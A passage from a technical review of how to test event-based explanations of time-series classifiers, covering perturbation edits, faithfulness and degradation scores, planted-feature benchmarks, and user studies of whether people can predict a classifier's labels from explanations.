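| Steps 20 to 25 copied from normal beats, average of ten donors | 0.38 |
| Edits of equal size in 19 other places, lowest result | 0.81 |
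| Late jump to the same height | 0.88 |
| Broken climb to the same height | 0.87 |
| Rise twice as long, same height | 0.89 |
| Rise with the same slope, but ending at 0.72 instead of 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Rise and peak moved five steps later | 0.88 |
| Top value held for three steps, so no sharp peak remains | 0.89 |

The region claim survives. Replacing the region lowers the probability by 0.52, while no edit elsewhere lowers it by more than 0.09.

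The claim that the classifier relies on the rise fails, because two quite different climbs to the same height leave the probability almost unchanged. When the series keeps the steep slope but stops at 0.72, the probability falls to 0.47. This rules out the possibility that the network accepts either a steady steep rise or a high value as sufficient evidence, with the high value compensating for the missing rise.

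The timing and the peak don't matter much either. A better explanation would be that the network gives this beat a high infarction probability because the signal reaches about 1.2 somewhere near this point. Neither a region test alone nor a high fidelity score would have revealed the problem with the original explanation.

The builder can also put a number on the failure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity, which compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs:

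infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)² over many edits.

The measure was designed for scores on individual inputs, but it also works for events. If the one-step jump falls in a cluster with a coefficient of zero, LOMATCE's surrogate predicts that the late jump will lower the probability by 0.40. The observed fall is 0.02, so this edit contributes (0.40 − 0.02)² = 0.144. If an explanation gave the rise a coefficient of zero, the edit would contribute only 0.0004.

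When the builder repeats this on other beats, it is better to compare log-odds than probabilities, because when a network is very confident, even large changes in its evidence may hardly change the probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99, for example, cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1. The results also need reporting beat by beat, or at least class by class, because an average can hide a group in which the edit does nothing.

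### Two events that can replace each other

Editing one event at a time can miss an event that matters. Suppose a network gives the infarction label when a beat has either a steep rise or a deep trough. If a beat has both, removing one doesn't change the label. The builder has to remove both to see that the network relies on them, and so should also edit the leading events in pairs.

Methods that disturb a series cumulatively are more likely to find such combinations. In *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2026) introduce SOFI, which ranks segments so that disturbing them one after another lowers the model's performance as quickly as possible. Grau and colleagues prove that the best ranking is unique under an assumption called modularity, which means roughly that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which other segments are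 already disturbed. The best order then runs from the largest effect to the smallest.

The rise and the trough violate this assumption. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.9 when only one of them is disturbed and falls to 0.4 when both are. The results are the same whichever event is disturbed first, so both rankings are optimal and neither event is the most important. Grau and colleagues prove that several rankings can be optimal when modularity doesn't hold. An explanation that gives a single ordered list doesn't show that other rankings may be equally good.

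In their experiments, SOFI's explanations were up to 16 times more faithful and 1.4 times sparser than those of the best competing methods. SOFI searches for rankings that degrade performance quickly, so it has a built-in advantage if the faithfulness score also measures degradation. Napoles, Grau and Salgueiro note in *Sparseness-optimized feature importance with prior knowledge and reinforcement learning-powered optimization* that the search improves a ranking by small changes and, with many features, can get stuck on a ranking that isn't the best.

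Grau and colleagues recommend that experts define the segments. An event extractor could define them instead, with each segment running from an event's start to its end. SOFI would then show which segments matter to the classifier, but a separate test would still be needed to check whether the classifier relies on the event named in each one.

### When the replacement favours one class

Much of the research on perturbation tests concerns heatmaps, but its results apply to event edits too. A common measure, the degradation score, compares what happens when one replaces the most important steps first with what happens when one replaces the least important first:

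DS = average of (probability after least-important-first − probability after most-important-first).

If the class probability falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 in the first three stages of one order, and to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in the other, the score is 0.42. A score of 0 means the ranking makes no difference, and a negative score means the reverse ranking would be better.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, calculated this score for four UCR datasets, including the engine recordings FordA and FordB. They used two networks, five ways of scoring time steps, six named replacement methods and a range of constants. They sampled 300 series per class and replaced up to half of each one.

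The choice of replacement could reverse the result. On Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing, one ranking scored 0.329 when Baer and colleagues replaced each step with an average of the steps around and before it. When they used random noise instead, the same kind of ranking for the same network scored −0.164. A builder who tried only one replacement would have concluded either that the ranking was good or that it was worse than its reverse.

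The differences between classes were just as large. Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two classes' scores from the average score. With two classes of equal size, the result is the lower of the two scores. On FordA, one network's best average was 0.205, obtained by replacing steps with zeros, and the adjusted score was −0.001. So one class scored about 0.41 and the other about 0. In the second class, replacing the supposedly important steps had no more effect than replacing the unimportant ones.

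Baer and colleagues suggest that the network associates certain replacement values with one of the classes. If a network associates a flat stretch at zero with infarction, flattening a rise in an infarction beat removes one piece of evidence for that class and adds another. The probability of infarction may then stay at 0.90 even though the network relied on the rise. Among the constants they tried, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores for the engine data, while negative constants usually gave negative scores, so being the mean doesn't make zero a neutral value.

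To guard against a replacement that happens to resemble one class, the builder removes the rise from infarction beats and also inserts it into normal beats. If the network relies on the rise as evidence of infarction, the probability of infarction should decrease in the first case and increase in the second. The resemblance alone is unlikely to produce both results.

Some failures are unrelated to the replacement value. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that removing a spike also changes the frequencies in the signal. A classifier that uses frequencies may respond to that change, and the explanation will then mark the spike as important. A builder can check for this by changing the frequencies while keeping the main events, for example by filtering out a narrow band. The framework from Mujkanovic and colleagues includes such edits, as well as edits that change only a series' mean or standard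 deviation.

### Planting the answer

Nobody knows what a network ought to rely on when it classifies real heartbeats, so researchers build artificial series in which they know what separates the classes. They train a network on these series and check whether the explanation identifies that difference. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this with forecasting models, which is that test results on real data depend on how one alters the inputs, whereas explanations can be scored against a known answer without altering them.

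*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for such tests. Each series is the sum of a background and a feature that differs between classes, and the software records which time steps contain the feature. It can then measure how well a heatmap's high scores match those steps. This checks only the claim about the region, so the builder of an event explanation also has to compare the named event's type and parameters with those of the planted feature.

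*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of how people respond to explanations, uses a design that would suit this check well. Each series is a 200-step random walk with a 30-step peak added for one class or a 30-step valley for the other. An explanation that gives only the location would be the same for both classes, so it could not distinguish them. The background would also be a hard test of the extractor, because a random walk of this length has around 99 peaks and troughs of its own, which would break the planted peak into pieces.

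*ShapeX* (2025) criticises benchmarks in which the researcher plants a feature much higher than the rest of the series, because a method can pass by marking extreme values. Some of the waves that matter in a heartbeat are no higher than the signal around them. For an event test, a better task would be to distinguish a steady rise from a late jump between the same two values.

Simple spikes are also too easy to find. In *What went wrong and when?* (2020), almost all the methods found the relevant spike in a basic version of the task. But gradient-based methods, which score steps by how sensitive the output is to them, marked every spike in the relevant channel when only the first one mattered. LIME missed the spike because spikes were rare. Methods that altered the input picked only the first spike, which was correct, but their scores were noisy because the altered series were unlikely. An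 event explanation that reports "three spikes" without testing each one could make the same mistake as the gradient-based methods.

### When the network finds another cue

A network can solve the task without using the planted feature. An explanation that correctly reports what the network does would then get a low score, because explanations are scored against the planted feature.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared planted answers with the degradation score. They made eight datasets of 150-step series, using four features: a shift in level, a pulse, a wave and a trend. The two classes had the same feature at random positions in noise, and differed only in its height or length. They trained two networks on each task, usually reaching over 90% accuracy.

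The two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Explanations matched the planted regions better for the class with the higher or longer feature in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score favoured the other class in six of the eight. Across individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. Baer and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different things, and mention that a network may legitimately use only the edges of a shift or a pattern they didn't intend.

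Baer and colleagues' level-shift task shows how an unintended pattern can arise. In both classes the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the shift lasts 60 steps, but the shift's height A is 1 in one class and 2 in the other. They then standardise the data. If they standardise each series separately, they divide it by a standard deviation of about √(1 + 0.24A²), which is larger for the higher shift. The noise outside the shift then has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in the class with the lower shift and 0.71 in the class with the higher one. By a rough calculation, that difference alone would identify the class more than nine times out of ten, so a network could do well using only the 90 steps outside the shift, which the answer key marks as irrelevant.

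Removing the shift is also a doubtful test in these datasets, because every training series contains one. The task doesn't define a class for a series without a shift, so the network's output for it is arbitrary. Changing the shift's height from 2 to 1 is a much clearer test, since it turns an example of one class into an example of the other.

That edit also shows whether the answer key applies. After training, the builder changes only the planted event and leaves the background exactly as the network received it. If the predicted label changes with the event, the network relies on it, and an explanation that names something else is wrong or at least incomplete. If the label doesn't change, the network is using another cue, and the builder should fix the dataset before using it to grade explanations. Giving both classes the same backgrounds and scaling all series by the same amount would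 remove the cue in the noise.

Agreement with experts can't replace these checks. In another study that Mozolewski presents, cardiologists marked the important parts of 20 heart recordings. The explanations overlapped with these marks more when the network's label was wrong (0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was right (0.50). Twenty recordings are too few to make much of the difference, but the result shows that an explanation can look medically sensible even when the network is wrong.

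### What the event-based papers have tested

The Dublin group's evidence is mainly surrogate fidelity. The robustness test for the decision tree disturbs the series, but it measures the tree's stability, not which events the network uses.

LOMATCE goes a little further. Mekonnen lists "performance decrease" as the measure for comparing LOMATCE with LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but this measure tests only whether a region matters.

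Mekonnen and colleagues don't test L2GTX by editing the named events, planting events for a network to learn, or running the method on a network trained with random labels. Kadous and Sammut recovered a planted rule with TClass, but they weren't explaining a separate network.

The group could start with cylinder-bell-funnel, a dataset it already has. In this dataset, the bell's gradual climb and the cylinder's plateau both end in a sharp drop. If the drop is the named event in an explanation of why a network labelled a series "bell", the builder can fill in the climb to make a plateau and leave the drop unchanged. If the network then changes its label to "cylinder", it was relying on the climb, however important the drop was in the explanation.

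## Putting the explanation into words and testing it on readers

Edits can show that a network relies on a particular rise, but this helps readers only if they can find such a rise in a new series. The builder therefore has to describe the event cluster in words and check that people can apply the description.

### From a cluster to a sentence

The sentence needs to give the type of event, where it occurs, how big it is, how many there must be, and which label usually follows. The ECG200 tree's condition "> 12.5" becomes "more than twelve short rises". A condition of "≤ 3.5" gentle falls becomes "three gentle falls or fewer, including none". Without "including none", a reader might think there has to be at least one.

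To find out which parameters the sentence can leave out, the builder drops one from the cluster's definition, recounts the events in held-out series and checks how many series move to the other side of the threshold. If ignoring duration changes the outcome for only 1 beat in 100, the sentence doesn't need to mention duration. If the editing tests showed that the output followed a rise's height and not its slope, the sentence should mention the height.

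Limits are more useful than a central value for describing where an event occurs and how large it is, provided the surrogate enforces those limits. If it doesn't, "nine in ten of these rises start between steps 50 and 90" shows that there are exceptions and is harder to misread than "70 ± 12". Seconds are better than steps if the builder knows the sampling rate. For ECG200, "the second half of the trace" is about as plain as the wording can get.

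The wording of an explanation should match the evidence for it. High fidelity supports "beats with many short rises usually get the label normal". The causal claim "the network labels this beat normal because of its short rises" requires a test showing that removing the rises from that beat lowers the network's probability for normal.

A domain term can replace a list of parameters, and Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that experts could supply definitions for the conditions in their rules. A cardiologist might recognise a cluster of peaks as the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat. To check, the builder can mix 50 events from the cluster with 50 other peaks and ask the cardiologist to name them all. If the cardiologist names 48 of the cluster's events as R waves and only 2 of the other peaks, the name fits. Even then, the medical term may lead a reader to assume that the network reasons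 like a doctor.

Language models write fluent sentences from numbers, but they also add things that aren't in the numbers. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025) used a language model to turn importance scores for smartphone motion data into text. Once the prompt described the sensors, the model sometimes treated the scores as measurements and used them to justify the label. Explicitly telling it not to infer any motion stopped this. On artificial data, the text was also more faithful when ordinary code picked out the important time steps first than when the model had to find them among 240 scores. For event explanations, this means letting a program choose the clusters, ranges and counts, and using the language model only for phrasing.

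### One cluster in three versions

Suppose a surrogate counts rises that start between steps 50 and 90 of a heartbeat, last one or two steps and climb at least 0.3 per step. It predicts "normal" if there are 13 or more and "infarction" otherwise. These ranges and the 92% below are invented. The builder could describe the cluster in at least three ways:

- Vague: "The network tends to label a beat normal if its second half is jagged."
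- Everyday: "The network usually labels a beat normal if its second half has more than twelve short, steep rises."
- Exact: "Count the rises that start between steps 50 and 90, last one or two steps and climb at least 0.3 per step. When there are 13 or more, the network labels the beat normal 92% of the time."

The vague version is easy to remember and shows a reader where to look. It is enough to tell a very jagged beat from a smooth one, but not to classify a beat in between, and hardly any single beat could prove it wrong.

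Readers of the everyday version can count rises, but they have to decide for themselves what "short" and "steep" mean. Two readers will probably still agree about a beat with 3 rises or one with 20. But a beat might have 14 small rises, one lasting three steps and another climbing only 0.2. A reader who counts all 14 will predict "normal", while the surrogate will predict "infarction" because only 12 meet the definition.

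With the exact version, everyone gets the same count and another programmer can reproduce it. But hardly anyone could apply it by eye, because telling a climb of 0.3 from one of 0.2 on a printed trace takes gridlines and careful reading. I would show the everyday sentence, mark the counted rises on the trace with a note such as "12 found, 13 needed", and put the exact definition underneath. The note also shows the reader that this beat narrowly missed the threshold.

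### Asking readers to predict the label

In forward simulation, a person studies an explanation, then sees new series without labels and predicts how the classifier will label each one. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's, even when the classifier is wrong. A surrogate tree's fidelity is calculated the same way, using the tree's predictions instead of a person's. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but people can't apply it.

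Asking people whether an explanation is clear is easier than testing whether they understand it, but it measures only their opinion. Pourghasem surveyed 12 people, three of whom were familiar with explanation methods. For each of 12 recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, they compared a language model's explanation with a fixed template filled in from the same importance scores. They preferred the language model's text in 78% of cases.

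The nine non-experts also rated the model's text as significantly more faithful than the template's. This surprised Pourghasem, because the template copies the scores and can't misreport them. The template's stiff wording may have lowered its other ratings, including the one for faithfulness. The significance test treats 108 ratings from nine people as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. But even a tie would have been a warning against using ratings to measure faithfulness, and the survey didn't ask anyone to predict a label.

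In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) asked 65 volunteers, all students and researchers in informatics, to predict a classifier's labels. The series were 24-hour curves of household power demand in Italy (winter or summer), pedestrian numbers on a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown (weekend or weekday) and power use at a car-charging station (also weekend or weekday). Everyone studied three typical series per class and then predicted the labels of ten new series per dataset. Some people also saw an altered version of each typical series that the classifier put in the other class. Others saw these altered versions and could also change any point themselves to see whether the label changed.

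The extra material did not visibly help. People who saw only the typical series matched the classifier 70.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for those who also saw altered versions and 64.0% for those who could experiment. Scores varied by 14 to 20 points around these averages, so the extra material may not have hurt either. All three groups spent about 16 minutes on the task. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who experimented may have found exceptions to a simple rule and dropped it, even though it would have worked on most of the test.

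When the researchers asked some participants what rules they had used, the most common answer was that a sharp dip at the beginning distinguishes one Chinatown class from the other. People who see only curves may therefore make up their own event descriptions.

The car-charging results show how much the classifier's accuracy matters in such a test. That classifier was right only 57% of the time, so a reader who knew every true label would have matched its predictions on about 57% of the series, close to the participants' average of 58%.

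### Rules written by a language model

In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (2026), Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues tested whether ready-made rules help. They trained a MiniRocket classifier and picked three typical series for each label it gave. A language model, GPT-5.1, then wrote short rules for each class from plots of these series. The researchers prompted it to consider thresholds, trends, peaks, troughs and plateaus, and to put one main idea in each rule.

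Twenty computer science graduate students or people with similar training each did two tasks, one on Chinatown and one on the ECG200 heartbeats. In one task they saw only the typical series, and in the other they also saw the rules. They were split into four groups of five to cover every pairing of dataset and explanation, in both orders. In each task, participants predicted the classifier's label for ten new series and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

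| Measure | Examples only | Examples and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both datasets | 0.784 | 0.861 |
| Agreement, Chinatown | 0.798 | 0.930 |
| Agreement, ECG200 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Confidence, both datasets | 2.90 | 3.94 |
| Confidence, ECG200 | 2.68 | 4.13 |

Thirteen people did better with rules than without, four did equally well and three did worse (p = 0.017). But each person had rules for only one dataset, and almost all the evidence that rules help comes from Chinatown. In the table, the ten people with rules for Chinatown averaged 16 points higher on it than on ECG200 without rules. The ten with rules for ECG200 averaged half a point lower on it than on Chinatown without rules.

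Under the Chinatown rules, the early values in one class average about 0.1 or more and then drop by at least 0.15, while those in the other stay close to zero and vary by less than 0.15. Håvardstun's participants had found much the same contrast for themselves, in the form of a "sharp dip".

For ECG200, the rules contrast a slow recovery after an early valley with a fast one. They also contrast a late part that often bumps upward with one that "tends to drift downward". These rules are closer to event descriptions, since a fast recovery is a steep rise after a trough. In interviews, participants said the rules were generally useful but complained that words such as "often" and "tends to" didn't help with borderline series.

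Martí-Pérez and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between vague and precise wording, in which vague rules resemble the way people talk about curves but are hard to apply consistently. That is plausible, but the trial didn't compare two wordings of the same rule. The Chinatown rules include numbers and the ECG200 rules don't, so the difference may come from the missing numbers or from heartbeats being harder to describe.

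The study has other limitations. The sample was small and technically trained, and people used to reading time-series plots did better (a correlation of 0.51), so a general audience might struggle more. Participants also saw the best of three rule sets, chosen by how well the language model could apply them. The chosen ECG200 set scored 0.74 in that test, compared with an average of 0.67, and the sets differed considerably in meaning from run to run. Ten people answering ten questions each should produce whole percentages, so the figures of 0.798 and 0.793 suggest that some answers are missing.

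Most importantly for event explanations, a language model generated the rules from pictures, not from extracted event clusters. The pictures showed what the examples of each class had in common, but the model had no information about which of those features the classifier used, so its rules would still have to pass the editing tests.

### Language models as substitute readers

Before the human trial, Martí-Pérez and colleagues had GPT-5.1 stand in for human readers on four datasets. When it was given rules instead of examples alone, its agreement with the classifier rose from 70% to 97% on Chinatown and from 38% to 92% on UMD, a dataset with three classes. Agreement didn't improve on ECG200 or on a dataset of robot sensor readings.

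For comparison, they quote human results from the 2025 study of simplification algorithms by Marti-Perez and colleagues, a largely overlapping group. Participants saw labelled examples and then classified ten new series. With unsimplified examples, they matched the classifier on 66% of the series for Chinatown, 72% for both ECG200 and the robot data, and 96% for UMD. On UMD, the rules only brought the language model close to what people had achieved by looking at examples. The rules could hardly have helped those people much, but a builder who relied on the language model would have expected a large benefit.

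The human baseline also varies between trials. With examples alone, people matched the classifier on 79% of Chinatown series in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. The classifiers, examples and participants differed, and the spread is as large as the gain from the rules. A trial of an event explanation therefore needs its own comparison group rather than a baseline from an earlier trial.

The 2025 study also used a language model to look for the best level of detail. GPT-4.1 received four simplified examples of each class and classified 50 simplified test series. Its best accuracy averaged 0.82 over eight datasets, with about 39% of the original points kept. For ECG200, the best result needed 53 straight-line segments, although 12 are enough to preserve 95% of the classifier's labels. A language model learning the classes from examples can apparently need detail that the classifier does not.

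### Confidence without accuracy

On ECG200, the rules raised agreement by about two percentage points and confidence by almost 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Since each dataset contributed half of the tasks, the table implies that confidence on Chinatown rose from about 3.1 to 3.8. People with rules were thus more confident about the heartbeats, where they were right 79% of the time, than about the pedestrians, where they were right 93% of the time.

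A rule about slow recoveries and late bumps gives readers something definite to look for, and finding it may feel like confirmation. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that this could make readers overconfident where the stakes are high. A clinician given a misleading event rule might stop looking for other evidence sooner than one given no explanation.

Average ratings of explanation quality also rose, from 2.75 to 3.70 out of 5. A researcher who surveyed only opinions would have reported a success and missed the difference between the two datasets.

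### Readers who already know the process

Unlike students looking at pedestrian counts, experts have expectations about what their data should do next, and this changes what forward simulation measures. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from paper-pulp production. The model was a forecaster, not a classifier. The operators explored a dashboard showing which sensors mattered to the forecast. The researchers then covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations.

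Only 4 of the 13 operators counted in this part used the explanations as intended. The others predicted where the process was heading from the sensors they normally read, as they do at work. If such a prediction matches the model's forecast, it may show only that the operator understands the process and the model represents it accurately. In the mining case, all eight operators struggled to find the information they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the display lacked sensors they usually rely on.

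Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden cases between correct and incorrect model outputs. If a network is right on 90% of the test series, a cardiologist who ignores the explanation and diagnoses every beat correctly will match its output 90% of the time. If the network is wrong on half of the series, the same cardiologist will match it only 50% of the time in a two-class task, and would need to know something about the network to score higher.

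### A trial for event explanations

None of these studies tested event primitives. In 2024, Mekonnen and colleagues left a human-centred comparison with other methods to future work. The 2026 L2GTX experiments didn't involve readers either, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a trial of event primitives with readers.

A suitable trial would give every reader the same example series with the network's labels. One group would see nothing else, another would also see heatmaps over the examples, and a third would see event rules with the counted events marked. A fourth group could see the same rules in vaguer wording, to test the trade-off. The test series must come without explanations, because a heatmap or event list for "infarction" would reveal the answer.

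Half of the series in the trial should be ones the network misclassified. ECG200 is too small for this because the FCN misclassifies only six or seven of its 50 test beats. In the FordA engine data, it misclassifies about 74 of 738 test series. The trial should also include some edited series in which only the named event has changed.

For the event groups, the researchers should score the readers' answers against both the network and the surrogate tree. If readers match the tree on 95% of series but the network on only 75%, they understood the rule, but the rule doesn't describe the network accurately enough. If they match the tree on only 70%, the wording of the rule needs to be revised.

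Agreement doesn't show whether readers would notice a bad explanation, so readers should also judge a mixture of real explanations and deliberately false ones. A false version could swap the class names, move the event to another part of the series or name an event that the network ignored in the editing tests. It should be as long and fluent as the real one. Readers also need some labelled series to check the explanations against. A fair score is the share of false explanations they reject minus the share of real ones they reject. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who rejects 70% of the false ones and 20% of the real ones scores 0.5.

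Readers should give their confidence as a probability of being right, rather than as a rating such as 4 out of 5, so that researchers can compare it directly with how often the readers are right.

The trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. On Chinatown, the scores of Håvardstun's participants had a spread of 17 points. If that is the standard deviation between people, a trial with two groups would need about 45 readers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Much of the spread comes from asking only ten questions, and with forty questions the trial would need about 26 readers per group.
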